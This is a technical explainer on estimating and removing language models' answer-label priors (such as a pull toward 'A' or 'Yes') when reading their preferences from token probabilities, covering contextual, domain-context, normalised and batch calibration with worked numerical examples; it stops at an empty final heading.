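# Calibrating answer-label priors in language models before reading their preferences

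## How a preference for an answer label enters a preference reading

A language model is a program that computes how likely each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) is to come next in a text. To learn what a model prefers, researchers usually give it a question with a short list of permitted answers and read off the probability of each answer. Economists have used this method to measure models' attitudes to financial risk, and AI safety researchers have used it to rank states of the world by how much models favour them. The model answers with an answer label, the token that records its choice, such as "A", "B", "Yes" or "very important". Many models lean toward particular labels regardless of the options those labels stand for. This tendency is the model's answer-label prior, and it affects every preference that researchers measure through the label. Calibrating the prior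 means estimating it and removing it from the measurement, preferably without also removing a real preference.

### Reading one forced choice

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used a portfolio question to read the preferences of twelve models. Option A offers an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and Option B offers 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They instructed the models to reply with A or B only and ended the prompt with "I choose Option", so the next token is the answer.

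For that next position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The researcher then takes the probabilities of the permitted labels. Some vocabularies have more than one token for the same label, such as "A" with and without a leading space, and Buchanan and Foster add their probabilities together. The choice of tokens can matter a good deal. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the Arabic-English model Jais picked C for 59.6% of the Arabic questions when the scoring pooled Latin letters with other letter forms, and for 28.5% when it counted Latin letters alone. C was the right answer to 23.7% of those questions.

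Some probability always falls on tokens outside the menu. For most of Buchanan and Foster's models the amount was tiny, but Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, put about a quarter of its probability there. Studies therefore often renormalise, which means dividing each label's probability by the total over the permitted labels. Take invented numbers: 0.54 on A, 0.21 on B and 0.25 elsewhere. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.72 for A and 0.28 for B. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

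L = log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = log (0.54 / 0.21) = 0.94

Renormalising leaves L unchanged, because the total cancels from the ratio. At the standard sampling temperature of 1, L equals the logit of A minus the logit of B. An L of 0 means an even split, 1 means that A gets 73% of the renormalised probability, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Negative values favour B. The label in the numerator, here A, is the reference label.

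This reading has two limits. Several commercial providers hide the probabilities, so researchers have to ask the same question many times and count how often the model answers with each letter. The option with the highest first-token probability can also differ from the answer in the model's full text. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites experiments in which this happened often, most of all in models that follow instructions poorly.

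### Three answer formats

The A/B choice between outcomes is the standard format for building a ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) showed models two descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", labelled them Option A and Option B, and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. They put each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. They took the share of answers that chose outcome x over outcome y as the strength of the preference for x, and fitted a utility for each outcome from many such shares. Buchanan and Foster used the log-odds directly where these were available.

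In a Yes/No question, the model judges one statement or act at a time, and the log-odds of Yes against No serves as the measure of belief, agreement or approval. Some studies have the model answer with a letter that stands for Yes or No instead of the word itself. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), A stands for Yes on one pass and for No on the next.

In a survey, the model sees a value or a policy and chooses a rating label, such as "very important", "somewhat important" or "not important". If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A researcher may take the most probable label as the model's rating, or number the labels 3, 2 and 1 and compute their probability-weighted average. With three or more labels, each label other than the reference label has its own log-odds against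 the reference, and each of these log-odds can be biased by a different amount. *From Retrieval to Weights* reports from earlier literature that survey-style questioning amplifies models' preference for particular option identifiers, so it is risky to take ratings in this format at face value.

### The log-odds as a sum

A simple model covers all three formats:

L = d + b

The term d is the preference, the part of the log-odds that depends on the content of the options. The term b is the label pull, the answer-label prior written in log-odds. If the two portfolios exchange labels, d changes sign and b stays the same. Because adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, a pull of b = 1.1 triples the odds of the reference label in every question where it applies.

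Buchanan and Foster's regression has this form. They model the difference between the two logits as a constant plus one term for the difference in expected return and one for the difference in risk. The constant corresponds to b, and the other two terms make up d. Their prompts always print A first, so the constant also includes any bias toward the first position. Separating the letter bias from the position bias requires presenting the question in additional ways.

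Buchanan and Foster also built menus in which d is zero by construction, by pairing each of 170 portfolios with itself. An unbiased model would give each label half of the probability. In nine of the twelve models, the less favoured label got under 5% on average, and in GPT-4o it got under 0.5%. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at roughly 58 to 42. They point out that this pull toward one label is harmless when the portfolios are the same, since the buyer ends up with the same asset either way. But when the portfolios differ, the pull can decide the answer if it opposes the preference and is stronger than it, so they cancel the constant before estimating risk attitudes.

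Outside such special menus, a single form of the question gives only the sum of the preference and the label pull. Suppose L = 2, so that A gets 88%. The model may prefer A's content by 2 and have no label pull. It may be indifferent between the contents and have a pull of 2 toward the letter A. Or it may prefer B's content by 1 and have a pull of 3 toward A, so that it usually picks the option it ranks lower. All three cases produce the same probabilities, and repeating the question only measures the 88% more precisely. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates seven political-science studies, runs into this problem with published results. The earlier models each saw the pairs in only one order, so a departure from an even split mixes position bias with a real imbalance between the slots.

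The additive model is an approximation, and its weak point is the assumption that b is constant. When Buchanan and Foster drew their portfolio pairs at random instead of by an optimised design, the estimated pull for Qwen 3 8B changed from positive to negative. On the identical-portfolio menus, paraphrasing the prompt reduced the share Gemma 2 9B gave its less favoured label from about 40% to about 9%. A value of b is therefore specific to a model, a prompt and a set of questions, and is best read as an average over the prompt and questions.

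### Where label leans come from

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic account. It tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with few-shot prompts, which show the model a handful of solved examples before the test question. One task was to classify film reviews as Positive or Negative. Depending on the order of the same four examples, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

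"Calibrate Before Use" traces the instability of few-shot prompting to three biases. Majority-label bias favors answers that occur often among the examples in the prompt. On a fact-retrieval task, half of the model's predictions repeated one of the four example answers, about twice the rate at which a repeat was correct. Recency bias favors answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. After three Positive examples followed by one Negative, the model predicted Negative nearly 90% of the time. Common-token bias favors words that were frequent in the large body of text the model learned from in pre-training. On a topic-classification task with equally common classes, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and across all the class names the correlation between a name's frequency on the web and its prediction rate was 0.67.

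Preference questions often come without solved examples, so majority-label and recency bias may not arise. Common-token bias still can, because it doesn't depend on examples.

These leans looked correctable because Zhao and colleagues found that together they typically amounted to a simple shift of the output distribution. For one film-review prompt, the model gave Positive a high probability almost regardless of the review, so the usual threshold of 50% produced many false positives. With the threshold at 68%, the same outputs were 94% accurate. In log-odds, the neutral point had moved from 0 to log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, as it would if a constant b were added. Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates the shift from an input with no content and divides it out.

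Zhao and colleagues took the word "calibration" from measuring instruments. A kitchen scale that shows 40 grams when empty adds 40 grams to every weight until it is zeroed. In machine learning, the word more often means matching confidence to accuracy, so that 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right. The two properties are independent. A model whose log-odds are always +6 or −6, equally often in each direction, may need no zeroing and still be badly overconfident if a fifth of its answers are wrong. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* makes this distinction by describing its two-option probabilities as diagnostic scores, "not calibrated probabilities of correctness". A question about preference has no correct answer, so only the zeroing sense applies to it directly.

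### Label leans in newer models

Bigger models, and models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), have partly lost the habits seen in GPT-3. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models in small and large, base and instruction-tuned versions, on question sets with equal numbers of each correct answer. The larger and the tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly. On one set of Yes/No reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time and the tuned version about 63%. A moderate lean toward No remained across the models on the Yes/No sets.

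*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) measures the lean toward Yes on Yes/No questions about logical inference as accuracy where Yes is correct minus accuracy where No is correct. Across 29 models, it ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, which answered Yes to nearly everything, to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25. The Opus score should not be read as a constant pull toward No, because Opus did well on three of the four kinds of question. It got only 25% right on the fourth kind, negated questions about invalid inferences, where the correct answer is Yes. A constant pull would also have lowered its accuracy on the other questions with a Yes answer, but it got 89% of those right.

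The evidence is most reassuring for multiple-choice tests. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to A in every question of a large exam benchmark, then to B, C and D, and compared the accuracies. When models answered directly, the best and worst positions differed by 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 3.6 for GPT-5.2. They conclude that scale reduces the bias, though the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 still showed a gap of 12.1. Reasoning before answering helped more reliably than scale, and models that produce long reasoning were nearly immune. But solved examples could bring the bias back, and with five of them the gap for Qwen3-1.7B grew to 56.9 points. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions instead, and some larger models placed the correct answers less evenly than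 smaller ones.

Exam questions tend to understate how much a model's lean towards a label matters for preferences. When the model knows the answer, d is large and a moderate b cannot overturn it. Preferences are often slight, and then the same b decides the choice. The task choices in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) support this. The researchers had 20 models pick one of two tasks and then start on it, and they fitted a constant for the first option, labelled A, alongside the preferences. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two occupational tasks by odds of 257 to 1, or about 5.5 in log-odds. On those tasks, the average size of the lean was about 2.4 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for models that reason first. Even a lean of 0.6 turns indifference into a split of roughly 64 to 36. The direction also varied with the type of choice. Mistral Large leaned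 towards the second option when choosing between questions to answer and strongly towards the first when choosing between occupational tasks.

Some studies find that an option's label or position has very little effect on a model's choice. In *PerSo* (2026), where models compared two persuaders in random order, 12 of 15 models chose the first between 45% and 58% of the time. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), replacing the letters on Ukrainian legal questions with other labels changed three models' results by at most 0.027, even when the models saw the options without the question. By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 0.109 to 0.923 across 27 runs. Neither a model's size nor its date reliably predicts its bias, so a researcher has to measure it in the prompt being used.

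### Artefact or preference

A consistent lean toward the letter A is an artefact in almost any study, because the letter means nothing in itself. A lean toward "Yes" or "very important" is harder to interpret, because those labels have meaning. If a model answers Yes to 80% of questions about whether an act is acceptable, it may be biased toward the word, it may have a permissive outlook, or the list may consist mostly of harmless acts.

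More questions of the same form do not help. Write L for question i as d(i) + b. Add any constant c to every preference and subtract it from the pull, and the sum is the same:

L(i) = [ d(i) + c ] + [ b − c ]

The data determine how preferences differ between questions, but not where their zero point lies. Every calibration method sets the zero point by assuming that a certain input carries no information, that preferences average out over a batch, or that swapping the labels doesn't change the question's meaning. If the assumption is false, the correction removes part of d as if it were bias. Each method therefore has to separate the part of a consistent lean that comes from the answer format from the part that is the model's preference.

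## Estimating the prior from an input with no content

Contextual calibration (CC) estimates the label pull b by assuming that an input with no content gives a model no reason to favour either label. The preference d is then zero on that input, so the log-odds equal b, and the researcher can subtract b from the log-odds on every real question. The method needs no answer key and only a few extra runs of the model.

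### Contextual calibration step by step

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a film-review prompt. It holds two solved examples, "Subpar acting" with the label Negative and "Beautiful film" with the label Positive, followed by the review to classify. The researcher keeps all of this and changes only the last review:

1. Replace the review with "N/A", then with the word MASK in square brackets, then with an empty string. Each time, record the probabilities of the labels and renormalise them.
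2. Average the three probabilities for each label. These averages are the estimated prior.
3. For each real review, divide each label's probability by that label's average.
4. Renormalise, so that the results add up to one.

On this prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive, where an unbiased model would have given 50%. If that figure alone is used as the prior and a real review gets 55% Positive, dividing by the prior gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.890 for Positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.178 for Negative. After renormalising, Positive has 0.890/2.068, or 43%. The review's label changes from Positive to Negative because its original 55% was below the 61.8% for "N/A".

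In log-odds, the correction is a subtraction:

log (0.55 / 0.45) − log (0.618 / 0.382) = 0.20 − 0.48 = −0.28

A log-odds of −0.28 corresponds to a probability of 43%, the same as before. CC subtracts 0.48 from the log-odds of every review that follows these two examples. With more than two labels, each label has its own constant, measured relative to a reference label. If the prompt changes in any way, the constants have to be estimated again.

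Zhao and colleagues average probabilities, which gives a slightly different estimate from averaging log-odds. If the three empty inputs gave 50%, 60% and 90% Positive, the average probability would be 67%, or 0.69 in log-odds, while the average of the three log-odds would be 0.87. One extreme input therefore has less influence on the usual estimate, which averages probabilities, than on an average of log-odds.

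Several later corrections have the same structure. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, write each as a rule that chooses the positive label when the log-odds exceed a reference point c. The corrections differ in how they set c, which CC gets from the empty inputs.

### The gains of 2021

Zhao and colleagues tested CC on GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2, with up to eight solved examples in the prompt. They reported gains of up to 30 percentage points. The largest GPT-3 gained that much when it sorted news stories into four topics without examples, rising from 43.9% to 73.9% accuracy. Their results also include a larger gain, from 22.0% to 59.7% on a task with 14 topics. CC had little room to help where the model was already accurate. On film reviews with eight examples, the largest GPT-3 went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

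These figures are out of date because they describe models without instruction tuning. In Bhatt and Ivanova's 2026 comparison, CC lowered the score of the base Llama 3.1 8B on four-option exam questions by roughly 10 to 14 points, and that of the instruction-tuned version by less than 2.

The 2021 experiments also showed that the choice of empty input matters. Zhao and colleagues compared the accuracy that followed from different replacement texts:

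| Replacement text | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| MASK in square brackets | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| Average over "N/A", MASK and the empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| Random keystrokes | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |

Every replacement improved on the uncalibrated model, but "the" and "the man." differed by about 10 points in accuracy on film reviews. A researcher with labelled reviews can see which works better. For a preference question there is no accuracy to compare, so the researcher has to justify the choice of empty input some other way.

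To find better empty inputs, *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) had GPT-4 write varied "null-meaning" texts, such as "A message without purpose." and strings of symbols, and averaged the model's outputs over them. It also warns that an input without information differs from one with neutral sentiment. A lukewarm film review has content, and "neutral" would be its correct label.

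### Domain-context calibration

Estimating the prior from an empty input can miss a bias that comes from the subject of the questions. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that reads medical notes and labels each patient sick or healthy. In ordinary text, medical vocabulary occurs more often around sick people, so the words that all the notes share may push the model toward "sick", whatever a particular note says. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. CC doesn't detect this bias because "N/A" contains no medical vocabulary.

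They demonstrated the effect with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, by having it label tweets as "hate" or "neutral". When the input was a string of random English words, the model gave the two labels about equal probability. When the random words came from the tweets themselves, it put 95% on "hate", a log-odds of 2.9. They measured domain-label bias as half the sum, over all labels, of the absolute difference between these two sets of probabilities, which is about 0.45 here. The two classes in the dataset are nearly equal in size, so a 95% prior on "hate" is clearly wrong.

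Domain-context calibration (DC) uses such random in-domain words as its content-free input. The researcher pools all the words from the unlabelled texts into one bag and calculates the average text length, L words. The researcher then draws L words at random, puts them in the prompt in place of the text, and records the label probabilities. After 20 draws, the researcher averages the probabilities and divides by them, as in CC. The random text keeps the domain's vocabulary, but it should contain no particular claim because it has no grammar and mixes words from all the classes. Fei and colleagues found that 20 draws gave a stable estimate and that 50 unlabelled texts supplied enough words.

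They tested DC on 24 classification datasets, with eight solved examples in each prompt and five random selections of examples. They measured performance with macro-F1, which scores precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common class. DC improved the average score by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3, and by up to 37% on the datasets with the most domain-label bias. On three tweet datasets with high domain-label bias, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 56.0 uncalibrated, 30.9 with CC and 65.9 with DC. CC can therefore lower scores substantially when vocabulary is the main source of the bias.

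In the same comparison, replacing "N/A" with one random English word already helped, and strings of average length helped more. Using words from the dataset improved results much further, but this last gain depended on the label names. When Fei and colleagues relabelled the hate task with the meaningless names X and Y, words from the tweets and ordinary English words gave nearly the same results. The domain's vocabulary matters when it can evoke the labels' meanings. This suggests that in a preference study, DC adds little when the labels are A and B but a good deal when they are "Yes" or "very important".

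### Labels of several tokens

Survey labels such as "strongly agree" usually take more than one token. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer labels tend to score lower. A simple way to correct for length is to take the nth root of the product for a label of n tokens, which gives the geometric mean per token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, show that this creates a new bias toward labels with predictable endings. After "Business &", for example, "Finance" is nearly certain, and its high probability raises the label's mean.

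Their method, normalised contextual calibration (NCC), takes the root first and then divides by the label's average score on five content-free inputs. These are an empty string, a single space, "N/A", the mask placeholder and "Lorem ipsum", the opening of a traditional dummy text.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the label "agree" a probability of 0.20 on one survey item. It gives the first token of "strongly agree" 0.10 and the second token, given the first, 0.90, so the whole label has a probability of 0.09. Normalising for length by taking the square root gives 0.30, which puts "strongly agree" ahead, mostly because its second token was easy to predict. If the empty inputs give 0.10 for "agree" and a normalised 0.25 for "strongly agree", dividing by these values gives 2.0 and 1.2. After renormalising, "agree" is ahead with 62.5%.

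Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested five models on eight classification datasets with labels of one or more tokens. NCC averaged 7.6 macro-F1 points above the next best method. Plain CC on whole labels, without the root, scored close to zero on some datasets, because dividing by a long label's tiny baseline made the method choose that label too often.

Applying NCC to attitudes calls for caution, partly because none of the eight datasets is an opinion survey. The closest is a set of film reviews rated on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and there NCC did worse than the uncalibrated probabilities for all five models, by between 0.3 and 10.2 points. The authors attribute this to the five solved examples, which had already shown the model every label and so left little to correct. A survey prompt that prints the full scale may have the same effect. The authors also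 say that calibration works best when labels have little meaning of their own, unlike "strongly agree".

The formula has another problem when labels differ in length, because the root applies to the evidence as well as to the prior. Suppose that a statement makes "strongly agree" 4 times as probable as on the empty input, and "agree" 2.5 times as probable. NCC takes the square root of 4 for the two-token label, which gives 2, and so ranks "agree" first. In terms of L = d + b, the method has rescaled part of d as well as removing b. If all the labels have the same number of tokens, this cannot change their ranking, though it still shrinks the differences between them.

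Guo and Yuan report that a method they call NCC repaired none of 15 cases in which a model gave nearly every item the same label. They describe scoring whole labels with length normalisation but don't mention dividing by a baseline, so they may have tested only the first half of the method.

### When the empty input has an answer

The assumption behind all these methods can fail because the model finds information in the supposedly empty input. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in QNLI, a task where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question and labels it "entailment" if it does. To calibrate, the researcher replaces both the question and the sentence with "N/A". The two texts are now identical, and the model leans toward "entailment". That is a reasonable answer to the prompt, but it gives a biased estimate of the label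 pull because it includes the model's judgment about the pair.

With one solved example, CC lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small version of Google's 2023 model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. DC lowered it to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that random word strings form accidental relations with each other and with the solved example. They describe the calibrated predictions as biased toward "entailment", but dividing by a prior that leans toward that label should push real pairs away from it. The cause of the accuracy loss is therefore less certain than their explanation suggests.

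The failure does not occur in every model either. On the same task, the larger PaLM 2-L improved from 64.7% to 69.7% with CC and to 69.0% with DC. Across all 13 tasks in the study, CC lowered the small model's average accuracy from 66.2% to 62.4% but raised the large model's from 75.2% to 77.8%.

A single text can also carry unwanted information. Fei and colleagues found that after calibration with "N/A", GPT-J labelled film and product reviews positive slightly too often, and a longer string of "N/A" increased this bias. The model may treat "N/A" as mildly negative, which would make the correction lower the negative label's score too much. Calibrating with random English words didn't have this effect.

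Even an estimate that points in the right direction may be too small. Guo and Yuan tested 86 combinations of model and label pair, using models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and eight solved examples in each prompt. In 45 of them the model had collapsed, meaning it gave one label to at least 80% of the items and was right about half the time. CC and DC each repaired 16 of the 45. In the 38 most severe cases, the bias measured on empty inputs always had the same sign as the average log-odds on real items. But in 18 of these cases it was less than 55% as large, so much of the bias appeared only when the prompt contained a real item. CC repaired none of those 18.

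### Choosing an empty input for preference questions

All of these experiments had correct answers to expose a bad estimate. For preferences, it helps to write out what the subtraction does. Let ∅ stand for the empty input. Then

L(i) − L(∅) = [ d(i) + b ] − [ d(∅) + b ] = d(i) − d(∅)

The result equals the preference d(i) provided that the model has no preference on the empty input and the label pull is the same there as on real questions. These conditions are more plausible for some answer formats than for others. The classification experiments do not test this, so the argument below is based on the form of the questions.

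In an A/B choice, the researcher can satisfy the first condition by putting the same text in both options. If both contain "N/A", any effect of that text applies equally to each and cancels. The same holds if both contain the same real outcome, as in Buchanan and Foster's menus of identical portfolios. With random words, the condition holds on average if the researcher draws the text for each option separately from the same bag, because a draw that puts "famine" under A and "holiday" under B is as likely as the reverse. Averaging log-odds is then better than averaging probabilities, because strong preferences between the words, in both directions, pull an average probability toward 50% and make b look smaller than it is.

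The second condition is harder to meet. A choice between "N/A" and "N/A" does not make sense as a question. The model may put most of its probability on words other than the answer labels, such as the start of a request for clarification, and the estimate would then come from renormalising the small probability left on the labels. Two copies of a real outcome make a better-formed question, but a model might break ties by a habit, such as taking the first option, that affects it less when the options differ. The estimated b would then be too large, and subtracting it could reverse slight but real preferences. Of the three, identical real outcomes seem the best choice for A/B questions, because they keep the wording and subject matter of the study. The researcher can also repeat the measurement with many outcomes to check whether b stays the same. If it varies widely, no single constant will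 correct the data. Like Buchanan and Foster's constant, the estimate also includes any lean toward the first position.

Yes/No comparisons lack this protection because they can have a correct answer even when both options are "N/A". The correct answer to "Is N/A at least as good as N/A?" is Yes, and the correct answer to "Is N/A better than N/A?" is No. Calibrating with either question would repeat the entailment failure.

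For questions about a single item, nothing cancels. The natural empty input is "Do you approve of N/A?", and using it as a baseline assumes that a model without a label bias would be evenly split between Yes and No. But No may be a sensible answer, since approval usually needs an object, and a person with nothing to approve of might well say No without being biased toward the word. Suppose that a model gives Yes a probability of 20% on the empty question and 40% on a real policy. CC divides 0.40 by 0.20 and 0.60 by 0.80, and after renormalising the policy has 73% approval. If the 20% reflects a bias toward the word "No", the correction has recovered a hidden approval. If it reflects a reasonable response to an empty question, the correction has turned mild disapproval into approval. Asking "Do you oppose N/A?" as well doesn't show which explanation is right, because No is a sensible answer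 to that question too.

Rating scales have a similar difficulty. CC assumes that the labels should be equally probable on an empty input, but "not important" is a fair reply to "How important is N/A?", and on an agreement scale the fair reply is the neutral midpoint. Dividing by the probabilities from the empty input makes that same label less likely for every real item. "N/A" is also ambiguous, since in questionnaires it commonly means that a question does not apply to the respondent. A prompt that sets a neutral context for the rating words avoids that ambiguity, but the context may itself affect the ratings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of how models' preferences shift with deployment setting, found that its neutral context produced a distinct pattern of judgments, not an average of the patterns from the other contexts. The study did not test empty questions, so this is only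 an analogy.

The meaning of random words from the items may affect the model's answer. A list of moral questions might yield a string such as "prisoners the beating without children consent", and a model that mostly answers No to it may be responding to the cruel vocabulary. In the hate-speech task, the class balance showed that a similar lean was an error. A survey of attitudes has no such standard, and the researcher may want to measure this general disapproval of harmful acts. DC would subtract the vocabulary's effect from every item, so an act would count as disapproved only if it scored below the scrambled text.

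With a single Yes/No prompt, the correction subtracts the same amount from every item's score, so it only moves the point that separates approval from disapproval and doesn't change the order of the items. It therefore doesn't help researchers who only rank items. Researchers who use it to report what a model approves of have to defend the claim that the model has no attitude toward the empty question.

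## Estimating the prior from a batch of answers

Batch calibration (BC) estimates the label pull b as the average log-odds over a batch of real questions. The pull is present in every question, so it remains in the average, while the preferences d differ between questions and may cancel. Using real questions avoids the problem of an empty question that has a sensible answer. The method needs no answer key or extra runs of the model, but it requires the preferences in the batch to average zero, and there is often no reason to expect that from a list of preference questions.

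### Batch calibration step by step

Zhou and colleagues designed BC for classification. With the answer labels Yes and No, it works as follows:

1. Ask every question in the batch with the same prompt, and record the log-probability of each label.
2. Average these log-probabilities over the batch, separately for each label.
3. Subtract the two averages from the log-probabilities of every question.
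4. For each question, choose the label with the highest result.

With two labels, this means comparing each question's log-odds with the batch average. If the average is 2, an answer counts as Yes only when its log-odds exceed 2. On a rating scale, each label has its own average, and an item gets the label that is furthest above that label's average.

Zhou and colleagues also give a running version for questions that arrive in small groups. When a new group arrives after n earlier ones, the researcher multiplies the old estimate by n/(n + 1) and adds the new group's average multiplied by 1/(n + 1). The estimate becomes steadier as groups arrive, so the earliest questions get the roughest correction. A preference study usually has all its questions from the start, so the researcher can compute the average once, as Zhou and colleagues did in their experiments.

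They found that about 10 unlabelled examples were enough for good accuracy. Measuring slight preferences takes a larger batch. If preferences have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, an average over 10 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of about 0.47 from the choice of questions alone. An error of that size would make an indifferent model appear to favour one answer by about 62 to 38. With 100 questions, the standard error falls to 0.15.

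Another version subtracts γ times the average, where γ is an adjustable strength. Setting γ = 0 leaves the answers unchanged, and γ = 1 is ordinary BC. Zhou and colleagues tried values between −5 and 5 and kept the one with the best accuracy on 128 labelled examples per class. Over 13 tasks, this raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 74.3% to 75.3%. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads decisions from a model's label probabilities. It fixes γ at 0.75, a value chosen from a sweep over 230 combinations of model and question, scored against correct answers. A preference study has no correct answers, so it can't choose γ in either of these ways.

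### Averaging log-probabilities or probabilities

Published versions of batch calibration differ in what they average. Guo and Yuan average log-odds, and Bhatt and Ivanova average log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues average the renormalised probabilities and divide by the result. The original paper is ambiguous, because Zhou and colleagues call the model's scores logits in one place, describe dividing probabilities in another, and include a log-probability term in their implementation notes.

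As with empty inputs, extreme answers count for less in an average of probabilities than in an average of log-odds, and over real questions the two averages can differ by a lot. For example, log-odds of 0 and 6 average 3, but the corresponding probabilities, 50% and 99.8%, average about 75%, which is 1.1 in log-odds.

Under the model L = d + b, averaging log-odds gives exactly b when the preferences average zero, while averaging probabilities generally does not. However, the log-odds average is sensitive to extreme answers. In a batch of ten, a single question with log-odds of −20 lowers it by 2. Researchers should therefore check the individual values before averaging log-odds, and anyone reporting BC should state which average they used.

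### The zero-average assumption

Write L̄ for the average log-odds over the batch and d̄ for the average preference. Then

L̄ = d̄ + b

L(i) − L̄ = d(i) − d̄, which averages d̄ − d̄ = 0

The corrected log-odds equal the model's preferences only if d̄, its average preference for Yes over the batch, is zero. We can't check this from the corrected log-odds, because they average zero whatever the model prefers.

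For A/B choices, a researcher can make the assumption reasonable by randomly assigning which option gets the letter A. A preference is then as likely to favour A as B, and d̄ is zero apart from sampling error. *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) relies on a similar idea. It searches for the instruction that makes a model spread its choices most evenly when comparing pairs of texts, and it measures evenness on random pairs without labels.

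Chance does not balance Yes/No questions about single items in this way. The average answer across a list of policies depends on the model's opinions of them. If most of the policies are harmless, a model with no label pull will mostly answer Yes, and BC will remove that approval as if it were bias.

*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) has the same limitation with scores from judge models. Without human labels, its method subtracts averages to find how a judge's scores shift between languages, but it can't determine the absolute level of the scores.

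### A worked example

In this example, ten questions each ask a model whether it approves of a different act. The model truly approves of eight of the acts and has a label pull of 1.5 toward Yes. The last column gives the log-odds of Yes when the question instead asks whether the model opposes the act.

| Question | Preference d | Raw log-odds, d + 1.5 | After batch calibration | Reversed wording, −d + 1.5 |
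|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.95 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.45 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.95 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.95 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.55 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.5 | −2.05 | 2.5 |
| 10 | −2 | −0.5 | −3.05 | 3.5 |
| Average | 1.05 | 2.55 | 0 | 0.45 |

Nine of the raw answers are Yes, and the only error is on question 9. BC subtracts 2.55, which leaves five Yes answers. This corrects question 9 but introduces errors on questions 6, 7 and 8, raising the total number of errors from one to three.

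This happens even though 2.55 is closer than zero to the true pull of 1.5. Subtracting 2.55 overcorrects by 1.05, which reverses the three preferences between 0 and 1.05. Leaving the pull in place reverses only the one preference between −1.5 and 0. When a model approves of most items on a list, slight approvals will often outnumber slight disapprovals, so an overcorrection can easily reverse more answers than the original bias does.

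Adding the reversed wordings solves the problem if the two wordings are true opposites for the model and the pull toward Yes is the same in both. For each act, the two log-odds are then d + 1.5 and −d + 1.5, which average 1.5 whatever d is. The average over all twenty questions is also 1.5, and subtracting it from the original ten restores the eight Yes answers.

An estimate from an empty question could do worse than no correction here. Suppose the model answers No to "Do you approve of N/A?", with log-odds of −2 for Yes. Subtracting −2 adds 2 to the log-odds for every question, which makes all ten answers Yes.

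Some other versions of BC get this example right. The average probability of Yes over the ten questions is about 86%, or 1.81 in log-odds, and subtracting 1.81 gives the correct eight. Subtracting the average log-odds at a strength between about 0.2 and 0.78 also gives eight. But this is luck, because we can't tell from the ten log-odds alone that these corrections are better than the full 2.55.

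The result also depends on the other items on the list. Adding two appalling acts, each with a preference of −10, lowers the average log-odds from 2.55 to 0.71. Questions 6, 7 and 8 then return to Yes, although neither the model nor those questions have changed. A Yes corrected by BC therefore means that the model favours the item more than the average item on that list.

Like CC with a single prompt, all of these corrections keep the questions in the same order. They move only the zero point, which can change the sign of preferences close to zero. The choice of correction can therefore affect a count of approved acts but not a ranking.

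### Setting a different average

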